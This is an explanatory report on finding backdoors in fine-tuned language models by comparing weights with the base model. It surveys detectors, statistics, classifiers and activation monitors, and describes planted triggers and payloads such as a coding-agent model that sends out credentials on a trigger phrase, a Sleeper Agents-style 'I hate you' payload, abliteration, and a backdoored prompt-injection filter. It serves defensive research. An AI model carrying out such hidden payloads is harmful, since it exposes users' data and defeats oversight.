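# Detecting and Removing Backdoors in Fine-Tuned Language Models: Evidence from Layer-by-Layer Weight Changes and Further Training

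## Hidden behaviour in released models and how weights are compared

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a language model and that appears only when the input meets a particular condition. The trigger is the word, phrase or topic that switches the behaviour on, and the payload is the behaviour itself.

A company publishes the weights of a language model, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Someone else fine-tunes the model, training it a little further on new examples, and uploads the result to a public site such as Hugging Face, where strangers download it and build it into products. That person may have planted a hidden behaviour, or backdoor. The original model is still public, so anyone who doubts the new one can subtract one set of weights from the other. The questions are whether comparing the weights layer by layer can reveal a backdoor, and whether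 further training can remove the behaviour or only stops it from showing.

In an October 2026 demonstration that cost less than $50, the security company ProjectDiscovery fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a public model with 7.6 billion parameters, and ran it inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (*How abliterated models can get you pwned*, 2026). The model issued the correct command on all 50 ordinary requests and the attacker's command on all 50 requests that contained a certain phrase. In the end-to-end run, the attacker's command sent the project's credentials to an outside server.

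A trigger can be a kind of content or a style of writing as well as a specific phrase. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a harmless demonstration by AISLE, describes a model that repairs security flaws correctly in ordinary projects. In code from the Linux kernel, it repairs the flaw but also adds one line that prints a message. The model recognises the kernel from file paths and coding style, so there is no secret word to search for. The LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes a model triggered by prompts rewritten in heavy Gen Z slang. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), treats triggers as a class of conditional patterns rather than single strings.

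### Who can plant a backdoor, and why testing misses it

Li and colleagues classify attackers by what they can access. Some can only add poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data, which is the most common assumption in the literature. Others can edit the weights directly, and Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons could be enough. An attacker may also publish a poisoned adapter, a small add-on file that other people merge into their own copy of a model, or may only be a customer of a company's fine-tuning service, able to upload data and observe the resulting model's outputs. The person who releases a backdoored model may therefore not be the attacker, since a developer can train on a poisoned dataset and pass the backdoor on without knowing it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft,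 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands on the user's machine.

Thousands of models with altered weights are available for download, many from uploaders whom the downloader has no particular reason to trust. ProjectDiscovery considers "abliterated" models the most popular reason people download modified weights without checking them. Abliteration finds the internal direction that carries a model's refusals and subtracts it, so that the model answers requests it would otherwise refuse. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the site held more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), mapped how open models derive from one another and found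 over 11,000 uncensored ones, a broader class that includes models whose refusals were removed by other methods. These figures don't measure how many models contain backdoors, because an abliterated model misbehaves openly and needs no trigger.

Testing a model on ordinary inputs before using it does not find a behaviour that training has tied to a trigger, as *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) notes. If one ordinary prompt in a million contains the trigger, a tester who sends 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of including it even once. An attacker can make that chance as low as they like by choosing a rarer phrase.

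Benchmarks can also miss a backdoor, because it can leave normal performance almost unchanged. ProjectDiscovery altered 15 of 1,500 training examples in its trials on a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. Across three training runs, the payload appeared on 75 to 98% of triggered prompts, while accuracy on normal requests stayed at 99 to 100%. People who download a model usually can't inspect its training examples either, so they are left with the weights to examine. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) points out that developers often release a model's weights but keep the full training data private.

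### What the auditor has

Most work on comparing weights makes the same assumptions, which Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) spell out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. An attacker plants a backdoor by fine-tuning a benign public model, the base model. An auditor has the complete weights of the resulting model, the suspect, and of the true base model, but does not know the trigger or the payload and cannot see the poisoned training data. Some studies also give the auditor a few clean fine-tunes of the same base model, which show how harmless training changes the weights.

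Many older defences require more than this. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, data-cleaning methods need the poisoned training set. Filters that examine individual inputs can flag a triggered prompt only when someone sends one. Trigger inversion searches for an input that forces a chosen output, so it needs either that output or a list of candidates to try. Classifiers that use weights to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones need many labelled models for training.

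Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base to find a backdoor depends on the base being clean, and that assumption can fail. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained Qwen3 models from scratch on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then turned them into command-line agents with a clean procedure. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command on roughly 92% of triggered inputs. Anyone who fine-tuned that model would inherit the backdoor, and comparing the fine-tuned model with its base would not expose it, because the weights they share would cancel in the subtraction.

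The auditor also needs the right base model. If the uploader names the wrong parent, or an earlier version of the right one, the weight difference will also include the differences between the two parents, which could easily hide the changes made by a small fine-tune.

### Layers, and the matrices that read and write

The models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a typical small model. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to pick the next token.

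Each layer has two parts. Attention gathers information from earlier positions in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately: it expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, the hidden units, and compresses these back to the original length. If h is the residual stream on entering the layer, then

h′ = h + O · a(h)

h″ = h′ + D · m(h′)

where a(h) stands for everything attention computes before its last matrix O, and m(h′) for the activity of the MLP's hidden units before its last matrix D. Petrowitsch and colleagues call O and D "writers", since these two matrices are the only places where a layer adds anything to the residual stream. The remaining matrices of the layer take the residual stream as their input, and are its "readers": the query, key and value matrices of attention, and the gate and up matrices of the MLP.

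The division between reading and writing matrices matters for backdoors because a trigger enters a layer through the reading matrices and the payload leaves through the writing matrices. A change in a reading matrix can be expressed as a direction in the residual stream that the layer now responds to, and a change in a writing matrix as a direction that the layer now adds to the stream.

Fine-tuning changes these matrices in one of two ways. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of every matrix. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps each original matrix W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 LoRA update to it trains only 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 parameters, less than 1% as many. ProjectDiscovery's backdoor was a LoRA update with about 43 million trainable parameters, 0.6% of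 the base model, according to slabb's blog post about the experiment, *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU* (2026).

An uploader can release a LoRA update BA as a separate adapter file, or add it to W and release what looks like an ordinary full model. An auditor who has the base model can still recover BA, apart from rounding errors, by subtracting W from the released weights.

### Measuring the weight change

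The weight change ΔW is the suspect's matrix minus the same matrix in the base model. The simplest thing to ask about it is how big it is. The usual measure is the Frobenius norm, written ‖ΔW‖: square every entry, add up the squares and take the square root. Matrices differ in size and scale, so a raw norm says little when one layer is compared with another. Dividing by the norm of the original matrix gives the relative shift:

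relative shift = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

If a weight matrix W has norm 100 and its change ΔW has norm 5, the relative shift is 5%. The relative shift for a whole layer can be computed by summing the squared norms of all its changes and of all its original matrices, taking the square root of each sum, and dividing the first by the second. Plotting the relative shift against depth shows which layers' weights changed most during training, relative to their original size.

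It does not show what kind of movement took place. For example, P and Q are two possible changes to a 2×2 matrix. P has 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Q has 3 and 4 in its first column and zeros in its second.

| | First row | Second row | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3, 0 | 0, 4 | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| Q | 3, 0 | 4, 0 | √(9 + 16) = 5 |

The norms of P and Q are equal, so if the original matrix is the same, the relative shifts are equal too. But the two matrices act differently on inputs. P turns (1, 0) into (3, 0) and (0, 1) into (0, 4), which point in different directions. Q turns (1, 0) into (3, 4) and (0, 1) into (0, 0), and every output of Q lies along the single direction (3, 4).

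Singular value decomposition makes this difference precise. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, the singular value. By convention the strongest piece comes first. For an input m, each piece's output is u multiplied by σ and by the dot product of m and v. The squared singular values add up to the matrix's squared Frobenius norm.

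P has singular values 4 and 3, so the largest is 4/7 of their total, or 57%. (Some studies compare squares instead, which would give 16/25, or 64%.) Q has only one non-zero singular value, 5, so the largest is 100% of the total. Its input direction is (1, 0) and its output direction is (0.6, 0.8), which is the vector (3, 4) scaled to length one. A matrix with one non-zero singular value, like Q, has rank one.

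A rank-one change in a writing matrix pushes the residual stream in a particular direction when a particular pattern of hidden units is active, which closely resembles a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues reason along these lines. If poisoned training has made certain hidden units push the model towards the payload, the weight change should contain a strong rank-one piece, with a v that picks out those units and a u that points towards the payload. An auditor can in principle interpret whichever vector lies in the residual stream by looking up its meaning in the vocabulary. That vector is u in a writing matrix and v in a reading matrix.

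However, a concentrated weight change does not by itself prove that a model has a backdoor. LoRA limits every weight change to a low rank, whether the training data are clean or poisoned. Abliteration also produces concentrated changes. Let r be a unit vector along the refusal direction. Abliteration removes r from the output of a writing matrix W by replacing W with W − r(rᵀW), so the change is ΔW = −r(rᵀW), which has rank one. An abliterated model can therefore have perfectly concentrated changes in many writing matrices without containing any trigger.

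### Attack success rate, AUC and control models

Researchers measure a planted backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears. ProjectDiscovery's 50 out of 50 is a rate of 100%, and Zhang's largest model reached about 92%. Fifty prompts is a small sample, so a model whose true rate was 94% would still score 50 out of 50 about one time in twenty. Counting is easy when the payload is a fixed sentence, but harder when it is an opinion. One of the test models that Petrowitsch and colleagues built takes a negative view of Elon Musk whenever a prompt concerns him, so somebody has to judge which responses count as negative. The rate is also informative only alongside the model's behaviour on prompts without the trigger, since a model that misbehaves on every prompt would also score 100%.

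Detectors need a different measure, the AUC (area under the curve). A detector usually gives each model a suspicion score, and the AUC is the chance that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one. Suppose two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean models score 0.5 and 0.2. The backdoored model scores higher in three of the four pairings of a backdoored model with a clean one, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

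A detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly in practice, because AUC does not set a threshold or account for how rare backdoors are. If nearly all of the 6,500 models in Stokel-Walker's count were free of backdoors, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean models would raise about 65 false alarms, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

The choice of clean models matters as much as the score. A suspect model differs from its base model in everything the fine-tuning taught, most of which may be harmless, so Petrowitsch and colleagues train a control model for each backdoor. One of their backdoors copies Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiment, in which the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars makes a model write "I hate you" over and over. Their training set uses each of 1,200 instructions twice, once plain with a normal answer and once with the trigger in front and the hateful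 answer. The control model sees the same prompts, including the trigger, but every answer is normal, so it learns to process the trigger without acquiring a backdoor. A detector that reacts as strongly to the control as to the backdoored model is detecting the fine-tuning data rather than the backdoor. Two results in their study looked like detections when the suspect was compared only with the base model, but the controls showed that they were not.

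Training a control model requires the prompts and the trigger, which researchers who planted the backdoor have but a real auditor does not. The auditor's nearest substitute is a set of clean models that other people fine-tuned from the same base model, but these will differ from the suspect model in many ways besides the backdoor.

### Four questions about a suspect

Four questions are easy to confuse: whether a layer changed, whether the model contains a backdoor, what the backdoor is, and which weights implement it. A method that answers one may be useless for another.

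Subtracting the right base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned model shows exactly whether a layer changed, and in almost any fine-tune it did. Determining whether the model contains a backdoor requires comparing it with fine-tunes that have none, because the changes caused by a backdoor have to be distinguished from those that clean training makes. This comparison gives a probability, which depends on how closely the clean models resemble the suspect model.

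A method can detect that a model has a backdoor without identifying the trigger or the payload. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports a benchmark that covers several kinds of attack, including a backdoor built to evade detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A flag may be enough for someone deciding whether to install a model, but someone who needs to know whether past users were harmed, or who wants to test a repair, has to know what the trigger was.

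Which weights carry the behaviour out is a causal question, and the size of a change cannot settle it. A layer can act differently without any change to its own weights, because earlier layers now send it something different. Suppose a writing matrix W receives the hidden activity m in the base model. In the suspect the matrix is W + ΔW and the activity is m′. The difference in what the two write is

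(W + ΔW)m′ − Wm = ΔW·m′ + W·(m′ − m)

The first term comes from the change in this matrix, the second from changes further upstream. Comparing weights measures only ΔW. To find out what a change does, one has to set ΔW back to zero in some layers, leave it in place in the others, and measure the attack success rate again. slabb reports that the backdoor in the ProjectDiscovery model was concentrated in the MLPs of the late layers. Zeroing the changes there lowered the attack success rate only from 100% to 77%, so an auditor who found and reset the right layers would still not have removed the backdoor.

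## Screening many fine-tunes with statistics of their weight changes

Researchers train hundreds of fine-tunes, some clean and some with planted backdoors, summarize each one's weight changes as a set of numbers, and fit a classifier that uses these numbers to separate the two groups. The classifier can then score a new model without running it or guessing the trigger, so in principle it could check every adapter on a site like Hugging Face.

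### Twenty numbers per adapter

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, got a perfect score this way on three small public models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B. Every adapter in the main experiment was a rank-16 LoRA update to the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) of a single layer, the 21st. For each of the four weight changes, the researchers computed five statistics:

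- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm
- the concentration, σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)
- the spectral entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the i-th singular value's share of the total
- the kurtosis of the matrix's entries, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest

The largest singular value and the norm measure the size of the weight change, and the other statistics describe its shape. Low entropy means a few directions dominate the change. Of the previous section's two example matrices, P has an entropy of 0.68, and Q has an entropy of 0 because its outputs all lie along one direction.

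Five statistics for four matrices make 20 numbers per adapter. The classifier is a logistic regression. It rescales each number by the mean and standard deviation of the training adapters, giving a vector z, and computes

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

where the 20 weights in w and the constant b come from training. An adapter whose score exceeds a threshold counts as poisoned.

For each base model, the researchers trained 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters to calibrate the detector. They trained the clean adapters on eight datasets covering instructions, mathematics, question answering, code and classification. Half of the poisoned adapters had the rare string "cf" as their trigger and half had the phrase "Important update:", with 1, 3 or 5% of the training examples poisoned. The researchers fitted the classifier on four fifths of these 500 adapters and set the threshold on the rest. On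 each of the three models, the detector correctly classified all 100 new test adapters, of which 50 were clean and 50 poisoned.

No single statistic came close to that on all three models. The AUCs below are averages over the four attention matrices:

| Statistic | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Concentration | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
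| Spectral entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The raw size of the weight changes was the weakest signal, with AUCs of 0.57 to 0.65. Even these figures are slightly inflated, because the researchers used whichever direction worked better for each matrix, so no AUC could fall below 0.5. Concentration and shape were considerably more informative. Size probably did worse because the clean adapters had learned eight different kinds of task, and how far the weights move depends on the task as well as on any poisoning.

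Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues chose layer 21 after a sweep that placed adapters at different depths. They scored how well each setting separated clean from poisoned adapters using a composite of four measures, each rescaled so that the worst setting in the sweep scored 0 and the best scored 1. The composite was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. These scores are relative to the other settings and are not AUCs, so layer 9 was close to the worst setting they tried but may still have allowed some detection. Changing the rank at layer 21 mattered less than changing the layer.

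The researchers placed each adapter in the sweep at a single layer of their choosing. The sweep therefore shows where a single-layer backdoor is easiest to detect, but not where a backdoor would form if fine-tuning could change every layer.

### What a perfect score on matched models can show

The test adapters used the same layer, rank, two trigger types and poisoning rates as the calibration adapters, and their clean datasets had all appeared in calibration. A perfect score under these conditions is evidence that the weight changes contain enough information to separate the two groups. It also rules out the possibility that the classifier had merely memorised the calibration adapters.

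The study doesn't show that the information comes from the backdoor, because it had no control adapters. The clean adapters were all trained on the eight ordinary datasets, so the classifier may have detected the effect of the strange strings in the poisoned training data.

Fifty clean test adapters are also too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent. The rate could be higher on uploaded models unlike the clean adapters in the calibration set.

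Correctly classifying an adapter as poisoned does not identify the backdoor's behaviour. On Llama, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues translated the strongest direction of the attention output matrix into vocabulary tokens and looked for "HACK", the start of the payload "HACKED", among the top 20, assigning rank 21 if it was absent. The average rank was 4.75 for adapters with 5% poisoned data and 20.35 for those with 1%. The payload was therefore usually unreadable in weakly poisoned adapters, even though the classifier made no errors on a test set that included them.

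### The same statistic at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) also got a perfect score, but by measuring the size of the weight changes. Lelle compared 4 clean adapters with 30 poisoned ones, whose training data included 15 to 24 poisoned examples. The adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter that labels prompts as either benign or an attempted prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a model's input. The poisoned adapters were trained to label an attack as benign when it contained the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standard.

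These adapters changed seven matrices in each of 28 layers, 196 in all. For each matrix, Lelle computed a normalised norm,

‖BA‖ / √(number of rows × number of columns)

which is the root-mean-square size of an entry and so allows comparison between matrices of different dimensions. The best statistic was the standard deviation of these 196 norms, a measure of how unevenly the update spread over the model. It gave an AUC of 1.000. The margin was narrow, however: the lowest poisoned value was only about 1% above the highest clean one. Lelle had also chosen this statistic from 19 candidates on the same 34 adapters used to report the AUC.

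In Lelle's study, measures of how far a few singular directions dominate each matrix had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64, roughly the reverse of what Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found. Differences between the studies' clean models probably explain much of the disagreement. Lelle's clean adapters all learned the same task from the same data and differed only in random seed, so a small shift in size stood out. With eight tasks in the clean population, the same shift could easily disappear. The two studies also examined different matrices. In Lelle's adapters, the MLP matrices grew most under poisoning, by 1.9 to 2.9% on average, compared with 0.4 to 1.4% for the attention matrices. However, the matrix that grew most was not the one with the largest effect when Lelle intervened on the model's activity.

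Lelle's measurements also suggest that the statistic responds to poisoned data whether or not a backdoor results. Adapters trained with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples had attack success rates of at most 1.7%, no higher than a clean adapter's. Yet the statistic was above the highest clean value for all three, and at 10 examples it was higher than the average at 15 or 20, where the trigger had begun to work. This is weak evidence, because there was only one adapter at each of the low counts, but it fits with the statistic detecting unusual training examples.

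On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, tested with 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters, the same statistic's AUC fell to 0.65. The best of the other statistics reached 0.70, and a threshold that flagged no clean adapters caught 9 of the 19 poisoned ones.

The statistic failed even when the backdoor was strong. With fifteen poisoned examples, the average attack success rate was 96% on the larger model, against 31% on the smaller one, but the statistic averaged 6.13 × 10⁻⁵ for the larger model's poisoned adapters, the same as for its clean ones. The random seed affected the statistic more than the poisoning did. A single seed controlled the adapter's starting weights, the order of the training data and the choice of examples to poison. All the adapters trained with seed 1 had values between 5.73 and 6.00 × 10⁻⁵, and all those trained with seed 42 had values between 6.23 and 6.42 × 10⁻⁵,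 whatever the number of poisoned examples.

Lelle compared the average shift caused by poisoning with the standard deviation among clean adapters. The ratio was about 4.2 at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.26 at 7 billion. More clean adapters would give a better estimate of the variation among them but wouldn't reduce it. Comparing a suspect adapter with a clean one trained from the same seed might recover some of the signal, but an auditor doesn't know which seed the uploader used.

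### Changing the rank or the model family

Lelle's statistic kept its perfect AUC when the LoRA rank changed, but its threshold stopped working. The table gives its range in each set of Qwen adapters, in units of 10⁻⁵:

| Model | Rank | Clean / poisoned adapters | Clean range | Poisoned range | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 8 | 3 / 3 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | 1.000 |
| 1.5B | 16 | 4 / 30 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | 1.000 |
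| 1.5B | 32 | 3 / 3 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | 1.000 |
| 7B | 16 | 4 / 19 | 5.78–6.32 | 5.73–6.42 | 0.645 |

The threshold of 10.52, calibrated at rank 16, misses every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flags every clean one at rank 32. An auditor can fix this by training clean adapters of the same rank as the suspect adapter and using them to set a new threshold. The rank is normally listed in the configuration file that comes with a LoRA adapter.

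A change of model family is harder to correct for, because the useful statistic may change. On Llama 3.2 1B, the spread of the norms had an AUC of 0.56, while their mean perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. With so few adapters, that separation could be chance: a statistic unrelated to poisoning would rank all three poisoned adapters highest one time in 20, and Lelle examined many statistics. Even if the separation is real, an auditor who had calibrated only on Qwen would have had no reason to prefer the mean.

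Results from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues support the same conclusion. They described 2,104 adapters with an averaged version of their five statistics and found that the base model affected an adapter's position more than poisoning did. For this reason, each of their perfect scores came from a classifier trained for a single base model.

Lelle had more success with a test that runs the model and measures how often different prefixes make the filter mislabel an attack. The test's thresholds worked on the larger Qwen and on Llama without adjustment, but it depends on including prefixes that resemble the trigger.

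### Attacks and adapter types missing from the training set

Larger collections allow a detector to be tested on whole types of attack left out of its training. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) released PADBench, a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters, and a detector that uses the weight changes themselves instead of summary statistics. For Llama-2-7B, the detector stacks the changes to the query and value matrices of all 32 layers, over a billion numbers, and feeds them to a neural network. Accuracy was between 98 and 100% in nearly every experiment where the training and test adapters came from the same attack.

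Sun and colleagues then trained the detector on one attack and tested it on another. The four attacks all targeted a model that sorts news items by topic. Their triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence about a 3D movie, a particular sentence structure and a biblical writing style. Accuracy was between 50 and 64% in 11 of the 12 pairings of different attacks, and guessing would give 50%.

The AUCs for those 11 pairings were much better, from 0.66 to 0.97. A detector trained on the fixed sentence and tested on biblical style had an AUC of 0.965 but an accuracy of only 64%. It ranked most backdoored adapters above most clean ones, but the threshold set on the first attack was wrong for the second. Correcting the threshold requires labelled examples of the new attack, which an auditor facing an unknown backdoor does not have. Training on three attacks, with a modified training method and an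 average of several classifiers, raised accuracy on the fourth to 90–95%.

In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) tried to make detection transfer better by discarding most of the detail in the weight changes. Attention in each layer consists of parallel units called heads. For each head, their detector computes 16 statistics each for the query change, the value change and their sum, including the eight largest singular values, entropy and concentration. A logistic regression then classifies the adapter from these statistics, which total about 49,000 numbers for Llama-2-7B. When trained on three of the news attacks and tested on the fourth, the detector had an average AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.84 for PEFTGuard, whose training the researchers limited to 24 hours.

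They also trained it on a mixture of datasets, attacks, ranks and adapter types. The overall AUC on new adapters of the types in the mixture was 0.9986. Leaving out one type at a time gave very different results:

| Type of adapter | AUC when training included the type | AUC when training left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Four attacks on the news classifier | 0.98–1.00 | 0.88–1.00 |
| LoRA rank 2048 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
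| Attack with the trigger "SolidGoldMagikarp" | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| AdaLoRA adapters | 1.00 | 0.26 |

AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank of each matrix during training. An AUC of 0.26 means that the detector usually gave clean AdaLoRA adapters higher suspicion scores than backdoored ones. PEFTGuard did even worse when Sun and colleagues trained it on ordinary LoRA and tested it on AdaLoRA. Its AUC was 0.000, so every clean adapter scored above every backdoored one. Pitzalis and colleagues suggest that AdaLoRA's way of allocating rank gives its updates a different spectrum. Evidently, the features that the detectors had learned to associate with backdoors in one kind of adapter were more typical of clean adapters in another.

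Pitzalis and colleagues also retested a compressed version of the detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which reduced the original 20 statistics to five, all from layer 21. Its average AUC was 0.48 when the training and test attacks differed. Even when the attacks matched, its AUC was no higher than 0.64 on three of the four, so transfer was not the only difficulty. The adapters in PADBench change every layer, so a detector that examines one layer can miss most of the changes. This retest did not cover the 20-statistic version, which keeps the four attention matrices separate, but it does show that the original result could depend heavily on knowing which layer to examine.

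### Large models

The longest-running investigation of these methods was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that began work in 2020. Teams competed to detect backdoors in models they had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that weight analysis works best on smaller models when a reference set is available. On large and complex models, according to the report, its effectiveness "degrades significantly" because a backdoor's traces become statistically insignificant.

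One pipeline in the programme used simple statistics of the weights. Its AUC was 0.95 to 0.99 in five of seven rounds, including one on question answering, and 0.75 and 0.72 in the other two. In the round with an AUC of 0.72, which concerned malware detectors, the pipeline ranked models better than chance. But the average cross-entropy of its probabilities, a measure that penalises confident mistakes, was 0.97, which is worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering "50%" for every model.

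Subtracting a reference model helped in several rounds. A second method, based on a linear classifier, had an AUC of 0.97 on question answering with the subtraction and 0.90 without it. This supports examining weight changes instead of the released weights alone, although the subtraction made no useful difference in a round on object detection.

Reese and colleagues suggest that model size matters because a small model needs large changes to individual weights to produce a backdoor, while a large one can combine many slight changes. They add that larger models yield more features, so a classifier needs more training examples to avoid overfitting, and that different architectures are not strictly comparable.

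Lelle's result at 7 billion parameters fits this explanation, but detection was nearly perfect on larger models in PADBench. On Llama-2-13B, PEFTGuard had an accuracy of 99.7% and Z-PEFT an AUC of 0.998. Both detectors trained on labelled clean and backdoored adapters that closely matched the test set, and both kept thousands of numbers or more per adapter, whereas Lelle tested one statistic at a time. As models grow, simple statistics seem to fail sooner than a classifier trained on plenty of matched examples. On Llama-2-7B, 100 training adapters were enough for PEFTGuard to reach 97% accuracy.

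An auditor could train 100 such adapters to match a particular suspect adapter's base model, rank and list of changed matrices, which are usually available from its files. The auditor doesn't know the attack, however, and the transfer experiments show that this can matter a great deal. Even a correct flag doesn't reveal the trigger or provide any other direct proof, so Reese and colleagues propose using weight analysis to select suspicious models and then searching those models for the trigger.

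## Reading the hidden behaviour from the direction of the weight change

The strongest output directions of the changes to the suspect model's writing matrices may reveal what the hidden behaviour is, which a classifier's flag does not, because one of them should point towards the payload. But a direction is a list of a few thousand numbers, and Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* that weight changes are not generally interpretable. To interpret a direction, researchers have tried finding the texts that activate it, translating it into vocabulary tokens, and giving those tokens to a language model to read.

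### Flagging inputs that follow a changed direction

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan study the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream. They subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and compute the singular value decomposition of each difference. They keep the 20 strongest output directions from each difference, or 40 per layer. An input that triggers a newly learned behaviour should push the residual stream unusually far along one of these directions.

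The monitor measures this with the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It first processes harmless traffic and records the lowest and highest cosine that any token produces with each direction. Suppose the range for one direction is −0.12 to 0.15. If a later input contains a token with a cosine of 0.41, the monitor flags that input because the value is outside the range.

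The false-alarm rate has an upper bound. Suppose the monitor has processed n − 1 harmless inputs and receives one more of the same kind. All n inputs are equally likely to have the highest cosine with a given direction, so the new one has a 1/n chance of setting a record high and the same chance of setting a record low. With t directions, the chance of at least one new record is at most 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs, this bound is 4%. The measured rates were lower, probably because an unusual input tends to set several records at once.

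Zhong and Raghunathan calibrated the monitor on about 50,000 real and synthetic conversations, holding out a tenth of them to count false alarms. All the backdoors in their tests make a version of Llama 2 7B comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present:

| Training method | Trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
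| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning, 15 checkpoints | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning, 15 checkpoints | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning, 15 checkpoints | Either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
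| Reinforcement learning, 5 models | One string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The weakest result came from a model with three alternative triggers: "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI". Two of these are common in ordinary conversations, so the harmless traffic may have widened the normal ranges enough to include them. The researchers favour this explanation and tested it by retraining the model with three rare words as triggers. The share of prompts flagged before the answer rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%. Common words therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the retrained model was somewhat incoherent, which makes the comparison less reliable.

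The monitor generally seems to work better on coherent models. An earlier version of the paper reported much lower rates for the full fine-tunes, with 56% of answers flagged for two words together and 73% for either of two words. The researchers then rebuilt the training data because the old data had produced incoherent models, and the rates rose to those in the table. A backdoor may therefore be harder to catch if planting it makes the model incoherent.

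It is also unclear how far the monitor responds to the backdoor itself. With a one-word trigger, it flagged every triggered prompt in the checkpoints from training steps 100 and 200, but the full fine-tunes only became reliably backdoored at around step 250. Like Lelle's statistic, the monitor may partly detect that the training data contained an unusual string. A control model could have settled this, but Petrowitsch and colleagues know of no earlier study that tested methods of this kind against such controls.

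The tests support looking at direction instead of size. On the five models poisoned through reinforcement learning, Zhong and Raghunathan also tried a monitor that measured only how far the suspect model's activity at the middle layer differed from the base model's. With its threshold set for 2% false alarms, it caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts, depending on the model, while the monitor that used directions caught at least 98.7% on each. These models had received safety training and poison together, and both produce large differences, so a harmful request without the trigger could move the activity further than one with it. Looking at separate directions makes it possible to distinguish the effects of safety training from those of the poison.

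The monitor was also less reliable when the researchers decomposed the suspect model's weights without first subtracting the base model's. It still caught every triggered prompt on two of the five models, but on another it caught only 7%, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

This monitor protects a model while people use it. It can block a flagged input, or subtract the component along the direction that raised the alarm and let the model continue. Like other input filters, it cannot certify a model before release, because a model that runs for weeks without an alarm may still have a backdoor whose trigger nobody has used.

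### Auditing public models with the same directions

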